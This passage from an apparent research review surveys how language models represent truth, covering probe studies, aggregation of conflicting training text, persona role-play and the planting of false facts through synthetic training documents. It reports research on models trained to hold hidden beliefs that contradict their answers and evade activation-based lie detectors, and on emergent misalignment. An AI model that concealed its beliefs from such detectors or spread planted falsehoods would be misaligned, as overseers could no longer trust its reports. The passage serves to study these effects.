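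Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model on data in which 99% of the examples were true. Within about 1,000 training steps, the model had memorised the answers and gave the correct one a probability close to 1 even after a false pair. A linear probe could not separate true pairs from false ones until about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. This order makes sense because a model must learn the right answer before it can recognise a wrong one.

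The second phase began later when the training data contained fewer falsehoods, and it never began when the data contained none. However, a simpler model with fixed attention did develop the signal without falsehoods. Some exposure to error may therefore help a model learn to represent truth. Small models trained on pairs of ordinary sentences also went through both phases. But each of these models learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment did not test whether the signal carries over to other subjects.

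### Checks in pretrained models

Larger models trained on ordinary text behave partly as this account predicts. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a question about someone's language was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Steering the model from false towards true tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences.

The researchers also studied copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. They gave these copies factual statements to complete, preceded by either true or false statements, and trained a probe to detect which kind preceded them.

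| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false statements | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

All three measures rise together for much of training, so the two phases are much less distinct than in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that rescaling creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal develops gradually over many layers. The results support the idea that models use the truth of earlier statements to predict later ones, but not the mechanism found in the one-layer model.

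### When reliable authors are wrong

On the persona account, a model represents whether the text comes from the kind of author who is usually right. In the one-layer model, the signal starts as a comparison with memory, and the "correct" answer is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. Either signal can differ from truth, as the following examples show. The last row assumes a model trained on text from before 1956, when biologists generally believed that humans have 48 chromosomes.

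| Statement | Truth | Signal for a reliable kind of author | Signal for agreement with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook names Canberra as the capital of Australia. | True | High | High |
| The same textbook names Sydney because of a misprint. | False | High | Low |
| A conspiracy website names Canberra. | True | Low | High |
| A textbook says that humans have 48 chromosomes. | False | High | High |

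Joshi and colleagues found a case like this in their arithmetic data. They trained a model on authors A, B and C, who used all four operators, and on others who used only the first three. One of the others, G, was usually truthful about all three of those operators. The table shows which meaning each author usually used in the data without a truthful group.

| Author | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
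|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | False | False |
| B | False | False | True | True |
| C | False | True | False | True |
| G | True | True | True | Not in the training data |

The model predicted that G, the author with the best record of truthfulness, would use the false meaning of operator 4, even though two of the three authors who used that operator in its training data were truthful about it. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's similarity to A, who matches G on two of the first three operators, whereas B and C each match on only one. When A and B were truthful about everything, the model correctly predicted that G would be too.

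Probes work on statements about cities more likely because the model compares each statement with what it has learned than because it infers the kind of author. An author's style cannot explain the result, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have the same style. A model could infer an unreliable author from the second sentence only by first recognising that the claim conflicts with what it has learned. Inferring the kind of author may matter more in longer texts or leading questions, and in role-play, where the prompt specifies who is speaking.

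Neither signal would reveal an error that reliable authors share and the model has memorized. The falsehoods in the one-layer model's data were random, so no wrong answer could become as common as the right one. A predictor can average out random errors, but a popular misconception may be the most common answer in its training text.

### Which corrections reach a model

Reynolds asks how facts can correct what a system produces, rather than whether text can teach truth. Model outputs have "derivative answerability" if the training text still reflects corrections that people made by checking claims against the facts. They have "live answerability" if a new discrepancy can still change what the system produces. For example, if a laboratory instrument reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, a change in the sample would change the reading. A model that works only from text might write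 the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, and a change in the sample would not affect its output.

Derivative answerability depends on what people were checking when they corrected the text. Propaganda can be as consistent and common as scientific writing, but its authors may revise it to please an audience or follow a party line. A model trained on it would learn the results of those revisions. The persona account is limited in the same way, because a group of authors can share a style and agree with one another without checking their claims.

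Developers now also train models by running the code or checking the proofs that the models write. Reynolds argues that this can strengthen derivative answerability, because the corrections come from a test and not just from someone's approval. But the test no longer corrects the model once training ends. For example, a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still cannot verify today's sales figure.

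A system can correct a new error only if five conditions hold. It must receive information about the relevant fact and be able to detect a mismatch. The check must not repeat the original error, and it must be specific enough to show what needs changing. The system must also be able to make the correction in time. Reynolds uses the term "profile" for the record of which sources and checks constrain a system and how they are connected.

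If this account is right, models working only from text should do well on facts that many texts describe consistently, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and new measurements. Giving a model access to medical guidelines should improve its answers about recommended treatments, while giving it a measuring instrument should improve its answers about a particular patient's condition. If the guidelines helped equally with both, that would count against the account. Reynolds proposes this experiment but has so far tested the method of analysis only on simulated data.

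A profile describes a whole system, including any tools and human reviewers, so a system can have a good profile even if the model itself does not represent truth. For example, the database filter that Ackermann and Emanuilov tested makes a system's answers depend on recorded facts without changing the model's activations.

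## Learning from text that contradicts itself

People who get a question wrong often get it wrong in different ways, so training text may contain one correct answer and many incorrect ones. A model that combines these answers could be more accurate than most of the people who wrote them. How much more accurate depends largely on whether their mistakes are independent or have a common cause.

### A vote among documents

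In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, Evans (2024) argues that models combine answers in this way. When a chat model answers a factual question without first reasoning in writing, it usually gives the answer that people gave in relevant training documents, without weighing the evidence. Documents have more influence if they resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in later training. In the formula for an aggregate of opinions, each author's weight aᵢ would then depend on the question and how reliable the source seems.

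Evans compares this with averaging many forecasts, with prediction markets, and with PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive. Such methods can outperform most individuals, but they usually fail if everyone shares a strong bias. Models can also answer simple mathematical questions they have never seen, so Evans considers it an inaccurate simplification to treat a model's answer as a majority vote among training documents, weighted by how similar each is to the question.

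The essay offers no new experiments, and its account covers only answers a model gives without first reasoning in writing. A model that does reason first can reach conclusions that no document contains. But most truth probes use a model's activations on plain statements, without such reasoning, so the account applies to the cases that probing studies usually examine.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes when a vote improves on individual judgment. Suppose that voters choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability p above one half, and that their votes are independent. Then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and a huge group is almost certain to. For an odd number of voters n,

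P(majority is right) = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Now suppose that on 30% of questions, one misleading report persuades all 101 judges to give the wrong answer. On the other 70% they judge independently, as before. The majority is then right with probability

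0.7 × 0.98 ≈ 0.69

More judges can't raise this above 70%, because the majority is wrong whenever the report misleads everyone. The limit would be the same if the judges were right 86% of the time on the other questions, which would bring each judge's overall accuracy from 42% back up to 60%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that such common causes affect almost all real votes. Jurors see the same witnesses, and scientists read the same data. One could try to restore independence by considering only cases with exactly the same evidence. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, as when an innocent defendant looks just like the murderer in a security video, and most jurors will then be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem that allows for such cases. On its assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels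 off below certainty.

### Models that outperform their sources

With more than two possible answers, a group can do well even if its members are usually wrong, as long as each member is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts and simulated experts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right and a randomly chosen error for each of the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text from 100 such experts. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly.

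When it instead chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it was only about as accurate as a single expert. *Transcendence* (2024) explains the difference through temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours probable answers. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and each of 40 wrong answers a probability of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is

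0.2² / (0.2² + 40 × 0.02²) = 0.04 / 0.056 ≈ 0.71

and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the experts. The model in this example has only copied the frequencies in its training data, and nothing in it needs to represent which answer is true.

Abreu and colleagues also simulated specialists who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough specialists, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided that the specialists wrote mainly about what they knew. The researchers present specialisation as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But they seem to have drawn each specialist's errors separately, so the experiment did not directly test a shared misconception.

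### Weighing the sources

A vote can also improve if reliable people have more influence. When votes are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is

w = log(p / (1 − p))

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters. To use such weights, a model needs some indication of which sources are reliable.

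In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that models can learn during training to rely more on reliable sources. They gave famous people random names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of these names and on questions and answers about them. One random tag marked definitions that fitted the answers, and another marked definitions that did not. They then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags. It answered questions about the new names somewhat better when their definitions had the tag that had previously marked fitting definitions.

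However, on one test the model did even better with definitions that had an unfamiliar tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to rely on the reliable one. "Reliable" also meant only that a source agreed with the rest of the training text, so sources that repeat one another's errors could count as reliable.

Weighing sources can also fail when a claim is repeated. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models tables with conflicting details about invented people, buildings and organisations. Most models preferred details from governments and newspapers to those from individuals. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, the models preferred the user's version to the government's. Repetition shifted their answers by about 30 percentage points on average, although it added no new source. When two users supported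 the same claim in a single table, the average shift was only about 6 points.

This experiment tested conflicts within a prompt, and training could work differently. If training has a similar bias, an error that a hundred websites copy from one report could affect the model almost as much as if each website had made it independently. Rephrasing web text to produce synthetic training data would also repeat the errors in that text.

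### When the majority is wrong

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a real case of a shared error. Most respondents said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although the capital is Harrisburg. They had probably reasoned from the same fact, that Philadelphia is a large and historically important city. Weighting the answers by confidence did not help, because people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

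Voting can make a group less accurate than its average member. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether works had a market price above or below $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so the professionals all had the same reason to guess low, and voting counted that reason once per person.

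Their solution is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predict. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to think it is Philadelphia, so "no" gets more votes than the group predicts. Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec describes the idea as paying extra attention to people who expect to be in the minority.

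Language models might be able to do something similar, since people also write about what others get wrong. For example, the sentence "Many people think the capital is Philadelphia, but it is Harrisburg" contains both the common answer and the correct one. People who write about Pennsylvania's government also tend to know its capital, so Harrisburg may be the most common answer in text even though Philadelphia is the most common answer in a survey. The share of people who hold a misconception is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn it.

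### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

To study shared errors directly, researchers need text in which they control the number and pattern of errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on such text. The main set contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15.

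In one version of the data, the incorrect solutions contain random errors. For example, a solution to 3(2x + 5) − 4x might correctly reach 6x + 15 − 4x and then give 2x + 11. In another version, the incorrect solutions follow a coherent false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The first step is then 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5, and the answer is 2x + 5. Every incorrect solution to the same type of problem contains the same mistake, so a model can learn the false rule as easily as the correct one.

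The usual test compares the probabilities of the correct solution and one incorrect solution. Suppose half the training solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are divided evenly among twelve random errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. It gets a perfect score on the test without favouring the truth, because the correct solution is more probable than any single error.

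Krestnikov instead calculates the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gives to all the candidate solutions:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σⱼ P(errorⱼ)]

The sum includes every solution that the error-generating program could have produced. For the model that copies frequencies, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so only a share above one half is evidence of a preference for the correct solution.

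### A modest advantage over random errors

The table gives both measures. In the second set of data, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

| Model parameters | Pairwise accuracy, random errors, main set | Correct share, random errors, main set | Correct share, random errors, second set | Correct share, coherent errors, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
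| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main set, only the largest of these models favoured the correct solutions over random errors. Its share of 59.0% is 9 points above the level expected from copying the frequencies in the training text, while its pairwise accuracy is 37 points above chance. On the second set, models with 12 million or more parameters favoured the correct solutions.

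The correct answer's low share in the smaller models is probably due to poor algebra, not a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on related problems with no incorrect solutions, the correct answer's share was only 64.1%, although it should have been close to 100%. A weak preference for correct solutions in small models could therefore go unnoticed.

With coherent errors, the correct share in the main set was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the incorrect solutions being slightly shorter. The models thus gave the false rule about as much probability as the correct one.

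When writing out answers, the largest model also did better after training with random errors, solving 52.8% of problems compared with 35.5% after training with coherent ones. As with the simulated experts, the correct answer can be the most probable one only because the errors split their probability among many alternatives.

The contrast between random and coherent errors is clearer when errors outnumber correct solutions. When Krestnikov included four random errors for every correct solution, 36.1% of the largest model's answers were correct, well above the 20% expected if it had copied the frequencies in its training data. With coherent errors, models preferred the more common answer. The smallest model preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it appeared in 60% of the data, and in 90% when it appeared in 80%. Pairwise comparisons are fair here because each problem has only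 one possible false solution.

### Errors that a model can predict

Some human errors vary from case to case but still follow a pattern. Krestnikov imitated this with multiplication problems in which the false answer is the correct one plus a number from a fixed list of ten, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. For example, if 3 is added when the first number ends in 2, then 12 × 7 becomes 87 instead of 84. A model can learn this rule, though it has to memorise the list.

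The table shows results for a model with 474 million parameters. In every row except the second, the share is calculated by comparing the correct answer with the same set of possible random errors, so these rows differ only in how the false answers in the data were chosen.

| How the training data picks the false answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% |
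| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By a sum of all the numbers, which the model failed to learn | 54.8% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results for random errors, a single false rule and the one-digit rule.

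The correct answer was still more probable than the particular false answer in the data, with a share of 65.1% when compared with that answer alone. The 43.4% therefore doesn't show that a predictable falsehood can become more probable than the truth. The rest of the probability went to other wrong answers, which could mean only that the model had become less confident in its multiplication. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and so could not test this.

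### Two experiments that Krestnikov withdrew as evidence

The paper's title refers to an explanation based on compression. A model can store the correct rules once and use them for every problem, but would have to store unrelated errors separately. On this view, models favour truth because it takes less space to store. The first version of the paper offered two experiments as evidence that the preference grows as the false system becomes harder to compress.

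One experiment divided the incorrect solutions at random among several false rules. Going from two rules to ten raised the smallest model's pairwise accuracy from 79% to 90%, but the correct share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The other used a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one false answer in the data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible false answers.

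In both experiments, a more complicated false system made it harder to predict which wrong answer would appear. The model therefore divided its probability among more wrong answers, which appeared in the pairwise measures as a preference for truth. Krestnikov now treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments. The withdrawal makes the remaining results more credible because they passed a test that these two failed.

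Another result complicates the contrast between random and coherent errors. The false rule that required only one stored number was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer had a share above 50% at every size. Nobody has yet explained why the models favoured the correct answer over this false rule but not over the others.

### Wikipedia with the names changed

Krestnikov also replaced names, dates and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, every replacement followed one fixed list, so a given city always became the same other city. The models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so they did not filter out the consistent replacements here either.

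With random replacements, the models preferred the original in 69.5% to 71.5% of comparisons. These scores don't show a preference for truth, since a model that only copied frequencies would score close to 100%, because each altered paragraph is one of a vast number of possible versions. The share measure did not help, even for paragraphs with a single replaced detail, because there were about 2,800 possible replacements on average. Even a model trained only on original paragraphs gave the correct detail a share of 5.6%.

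The Wikipedia results therefore support the conclusion about coherent errors but provide no evidence about random ones. All the evidence on shares comes from one author's experiments, mostly with mathematics and with models far smaller than current chat models. The experiments measured the probabilities of answers, so they do not show whether a probe would find separate signals for the correct and false rules.

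A false rule may be easier to detect when its results conflict with other text. Krestnikov tested this by adding tasks that checked the results of the false rules. In the smallest model, pairwise accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. In the model with 86 million parameters, it rose only from 51.4% to 60.5%, and Krestnikov did not measure the share. Even so, real text contains many such checks, including reports of events that proved people wrong.

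### Which human errors should cancel out

These results suggest that the pattern of an error matters at least as much as how often people make it. The table applies this to errors that might appear in training text.

| Error | Pattern | Likely effect on an aggregate of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Misprints and misremembered dates | Different in each text | The errors mostly cancel out |
| The belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | The same in many casual texts, but rare in reference works | Depends on how much weight the model gives to better sources |
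| A false figure that many websites copy from one report | The same everywhere, with only one origin | Likely to remain |
| A false claim that mainly one political group repeats | Predictable from who is writing | The model can learn both answers and choose between them by context |
| A mistake in all the textbooks of a period | The same among the most reliable authors | Remains until other text reveals the mistake |

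More training text should reduce the first kind of error but may do little about the others. Most TruthfulQA questions concern errors of the second kind, which is one reason larger models did not automatically do better on it. With the fourth kind, a model can avoid averaging the conflicting answers by inferring what sort of author is writing.

Random errors are therefore a fairly weak objection to the idea that a truth signal is an aggregate of opinions. If the signal follows the most common answer, it can be accurate even when most authors are wrong. It would differ from the facts mainly where many people make the same error.

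People's different notions of truth probably behave more like coherent errors than random ones. Someone who calls a sincere mistake "true" is usually following a pattern, since such answers in the surveys depended on the speaker's information and on how the question referred to the speaker. A model can learn that pattern from context, just as the small models learned that a digit in the problem determined the false answer. With more training text, the model would then learn when people use "true" this way, and the usage would not average out.

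## Beliefs of historical figures and implanted facts

In Charles Darwin's time, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether, an idea they have since abandoned. A language model trained on modern text has probably learned both that there is no aether and that educated Victorians thought there was. Researchers can therefore keep the facts the same, change who endorses the claim, and check whether a truth probe's output changes.

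The table shows how high a probe should score the claim that the aether transmits light, depending on what the signal follows.

| What the signal follows | Ordinary assistant | Model playing Darwin | Model further trained on documents that affirm the aether |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Low | Low | Low |
| The training text | Low | Low | High |
| The speaker | Low | High | High, if the model now affirms the aether itself |

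### Playing characters from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that they would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the aether but not the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both kinds of claim are false, so a signal that follows only the facts should treat them alike.

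The researchers used four methods to make Llama 3.3 70B take on each persona. The simplest was a prompt describing the character and the limits of what people knew at the time. The second gave the model up to 32 questions with first-person biographical answers, without ever naming the character. The third fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough, called character training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, and then trains it to describe itself as the character.

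The model identified itself as the character in every test with a persona prompt and in 98.4% of tests after fine-tuning, but in only about half of tests after 32 biographical answers.

To measure what happened to the truth signal, Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on the true and false statements of Marks and Tegmark. They then rescaled the scores:

calibrated score = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

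Here s is the probe's score for a claim, m_F is the average score of false statements, and m_T is the average score of true ones. The rescaled score is 0 for a claim that scores the same as the average false statement and 1 for a claim that scores the same as the average true one. The lift is the increase in the rescaled score after training. If m_F is −2 and m_T is 2, a claim whose probe score rises from −1 to −0.8 has a lift of 0.2/4 = 0.05.

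For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They tested these models on false claims in 13 categories, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

They also tested how firmly each model held to its claims. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked the model whether it was sure and told it that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

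| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift | Claims defended when challenged | Answers that reason from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned role-play | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuned role-play changed what the model wrote much more than it changed the probe's reading. The model defended true claims from the persona's era 64.9% of the time, over four times as often as it defended the persona's false beliefs. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin affirmed the aether but withdrew the claim when challenged, explaining that he was not a physicist. It stayed in character while giving up the false belief, which is hard to explain if the probe's reading simply tracks what the persona believes.

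The probe's scores were also weakly related to the model's behaviour. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The relationship held for 14 of the 15 personas.

### The protection gap

Role-play lowered the probe's uncalibrated scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, but the persona's own false beliefs lost the least. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference the protection gap:

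gap = Δ(believed) − Δ(rejected)

Here Δ is how much a persona prompt changes a group's average score. At layer 30, for example, both groups moved away from "true", with Δ = −0.91 for believed falsehoods and Δ = −1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.97.

At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for fine-tuned role-play, 0.86 for persona prompts, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for biographical answers. The scores are uncalibrated, so a gap of 0.93 can occur with a lift of only 0.05.

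The choice of layer matters because the researchers trained the probe on plain text and applied it to chats. In chat format, the probe ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, but its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56. The poor performance at the earlier layers casts some doubt on the lift of 0.124 for character training, since the paper elsewhere gives the same number as a calibrated protection gap at layer 30. The corresponding gap at layer 56 was 0.201, so the evidence that character training affects the signal does not depend on layer 30.

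The evidence for the gap is weaker for lighter role-play. In one control, biographical answers about other people from the study produced a gap of 0.67 at layer 30, compared with 0.88 for answers about the right person and 0.33 for neutral encyclopaedia facts. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the general setting of the conversation. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, however, only answers about the right person produced a positive gap. When the researchers retrained the probe on the fine-tuned Llama models and calibrated its scores, ordinary role-play showed no protection at layer 56.

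### A separate direction for what people once believed

A truth probe might respond to role-play because it partly detects what the character would endorse. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate believed falsehoods from rejected ones. It was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.023.

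Ying and colleagues showed that probes at right angles can still give similar scores, so the average scores are better evidence here than the angle between the probes. Without a persona, the truth probe's average score was −1.10 for falsehoods that people of the era believed, −0.97 for falsehoods they rejected and 0.41 for true claims they accepted. False claims that were once widely believed therefore scored no higher than those that were rejected.

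The model's activations therefore seem to contain information about what people of an era would have endorsed, separately from the truth signal. This supports part of Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis, that models represent kinds of authors. But the second probe's task may have been easier than recognising an era's beliefs. The instructions for writing rejected falsehoods specified invented historical events, while those for believed falsehoods specified outdated theories and common misconceptions. A classifier given only the text might also tell many of them apart.

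The result is evidence that the signal does not add up everything anyone has ever believed. The signal could still follow modern consensus, because modern reference works contradict both kinds of falsehood.

### Training that changes more than the role

Character training raised the probe's readings for the persona's false beliefs relative to rejected falsehoods, and lowered them for modern truths that the persona's era rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. The increase appeared with both the original model's probe and retrained probes. The decrease appeared only with retrained probes, so it depends more on how training changed the truth direction. After training, the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

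Emergent misalignment produced the largest lift, which was just as large with the original probe. The models defended their false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% compared with 35%), so they were not just refusing to back down. A character model trained with the same method and number of examples had a smaller lift.

However, the two figures in the comparison with role-play cover different claims. The lift of 0.28 comes from claims about atrocities, whose scores rose most, while scores for neutral claims hardly changed. The defence rate of 56% covers all 13 categories. Many of the claims about atrocities also express moral judgements, such as that a dictator was a great leader, so a higher score could mean that the model now endorses those judgements, without any change in how it represents historical events. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives the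 model a different worldview, whereas ordinary role-play uses a character it can already imitate.

Probes also become harder to trust after such training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm these beliefs. Activation-based lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A low lift is therefore weak evidence that training left a model's beliefs unchanged.

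### A scholar living in 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a stronger effect from role-play. When models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they labelled 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings for these claims also shifted towards "true".

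Ghosh found that removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%, even though these directions seem to carry a signal that follows the speaker. Another probe read the activation at the answer, and its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing its direction reduced the effect by only 1% to 18%.

A toy example shows how a signal can match the answers so closely without producing them. Suppose a model answers "true" when

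0.1t + 0.9r > 0

where t is its truth signal and r is a separate signal for what the character would say. Taking on the persona changes both from −1 to 1, so the sum rises from −1 to 1. If researchers remove t, the sum still rises from −0.9 to 0.9, which is 90% of the original change. Yet t matches the answer every time, and steering could also change the answer by adding more than 10 to t. Unlike steering, removal therefore tests whether the model normally depends on a direction.

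Ghosh's result is a problem for the standard of use proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein, at least in role-play. The result is not conclusive, because the experiments covered only linear probes and may have left some information about truth in place, as earlier removal experiments may have. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the change in the answers.

The two studies may disagree about probe readings because they took them in different situations. Ghosh's models had to judge the claims in the role of the scholar, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of a plain statement in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when the statement was in the model's own reply, but neither of their setups asked for a verdict. When a model has to give a verdict, the probe may partly detect the coming answer, as may the directions that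 changed when Poulis and colleagues asked for a verdict.

In work by Lampinen and colleagues, the signal also seems to follow the speaker. They used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the factuality readings clearly oscillated. Steering along such directions also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. A direction that indicates truth in an isolated statement may therefore represent something else during a debate.

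### Taking earlier statements as true

Earlier text can change a probe's output even without a character. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this by putting relevant premises before a claim. In one example, the claim was about whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The prompt described each premise as either correct or incorrect.

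The table shows the average probability of truth that a probe assigned to answers in Llama-2-7B. The probe was trained on questions and answers without premises.

| Premises in the prompt | Answer the premises support | Answer the premises contradict |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Described as correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

If the model relied only on its own knowledge, it should make no difference whether the prompt calls a true premise correct or incorrect. If it relied only on the prompt, calling the premise incorrect should remove the premise's support for the answer. The readings fell between these two predictions. In the later layers of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained to follow instructions relied more on what the prompt asserted than the other version did.

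For the same probe, unrelated premises shifted the reading about 90% as much as relevant ones on average, so some of the shift was not a response to evidence. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced that figure to 58%.

Another set of examples described pictures that the model could not see. In one, the premise was that four children are playing in water, and the claim was that the children are wet. Claims of this kind averaged 0.67 when the premise was labeled correct in the prompt and 0.71 when it was labeled incorrect. The probe apparently responded more to the connection between "water" and "wet" than to the label.

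The researchers then steered the premises' activations towards falsehood in Llama-2-13B. This lowered the probe's reading by up to about ten percentage points for answers the premises supported, and raised it for answers they contradicted. So the direction affects how the model combines statements. This is consistent with Ghosh's result, because a premise could affect the reading of a later claim even if the final answer depended mainly on something else.

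### Facts implanted by documents

Further training can add thousands of documents to what a model has learned, while a prompt adds a few sentences, so training is a better test of whether the signal follows the training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Believe It or Not*. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as established, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They gave other copies of Llama the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for the same claim instead.

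A standard truth probe gave similar results for the two methods. For most claims, it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the correct version as false, though both methods worked less well on the most implausible claims.

The difference appeared when the researchers told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles. The models trained on documents changed their answers only slightly, while the prompted models gave up the claim much more often. A high reading on a standard probe can therefore reflect the current prompt rather than a belief that lasts under questioning.

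Slocum and colleagues also tried to find a direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
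|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Never |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Plausible technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Yes |

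The signal thus seems to follow the new documents most completely when little other text contradicts them. For gravity, the model's training data also includes text about orbits, tides and physics experiments that contradicts the false law. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so part of the model's processing evidently still drew on the correct law.

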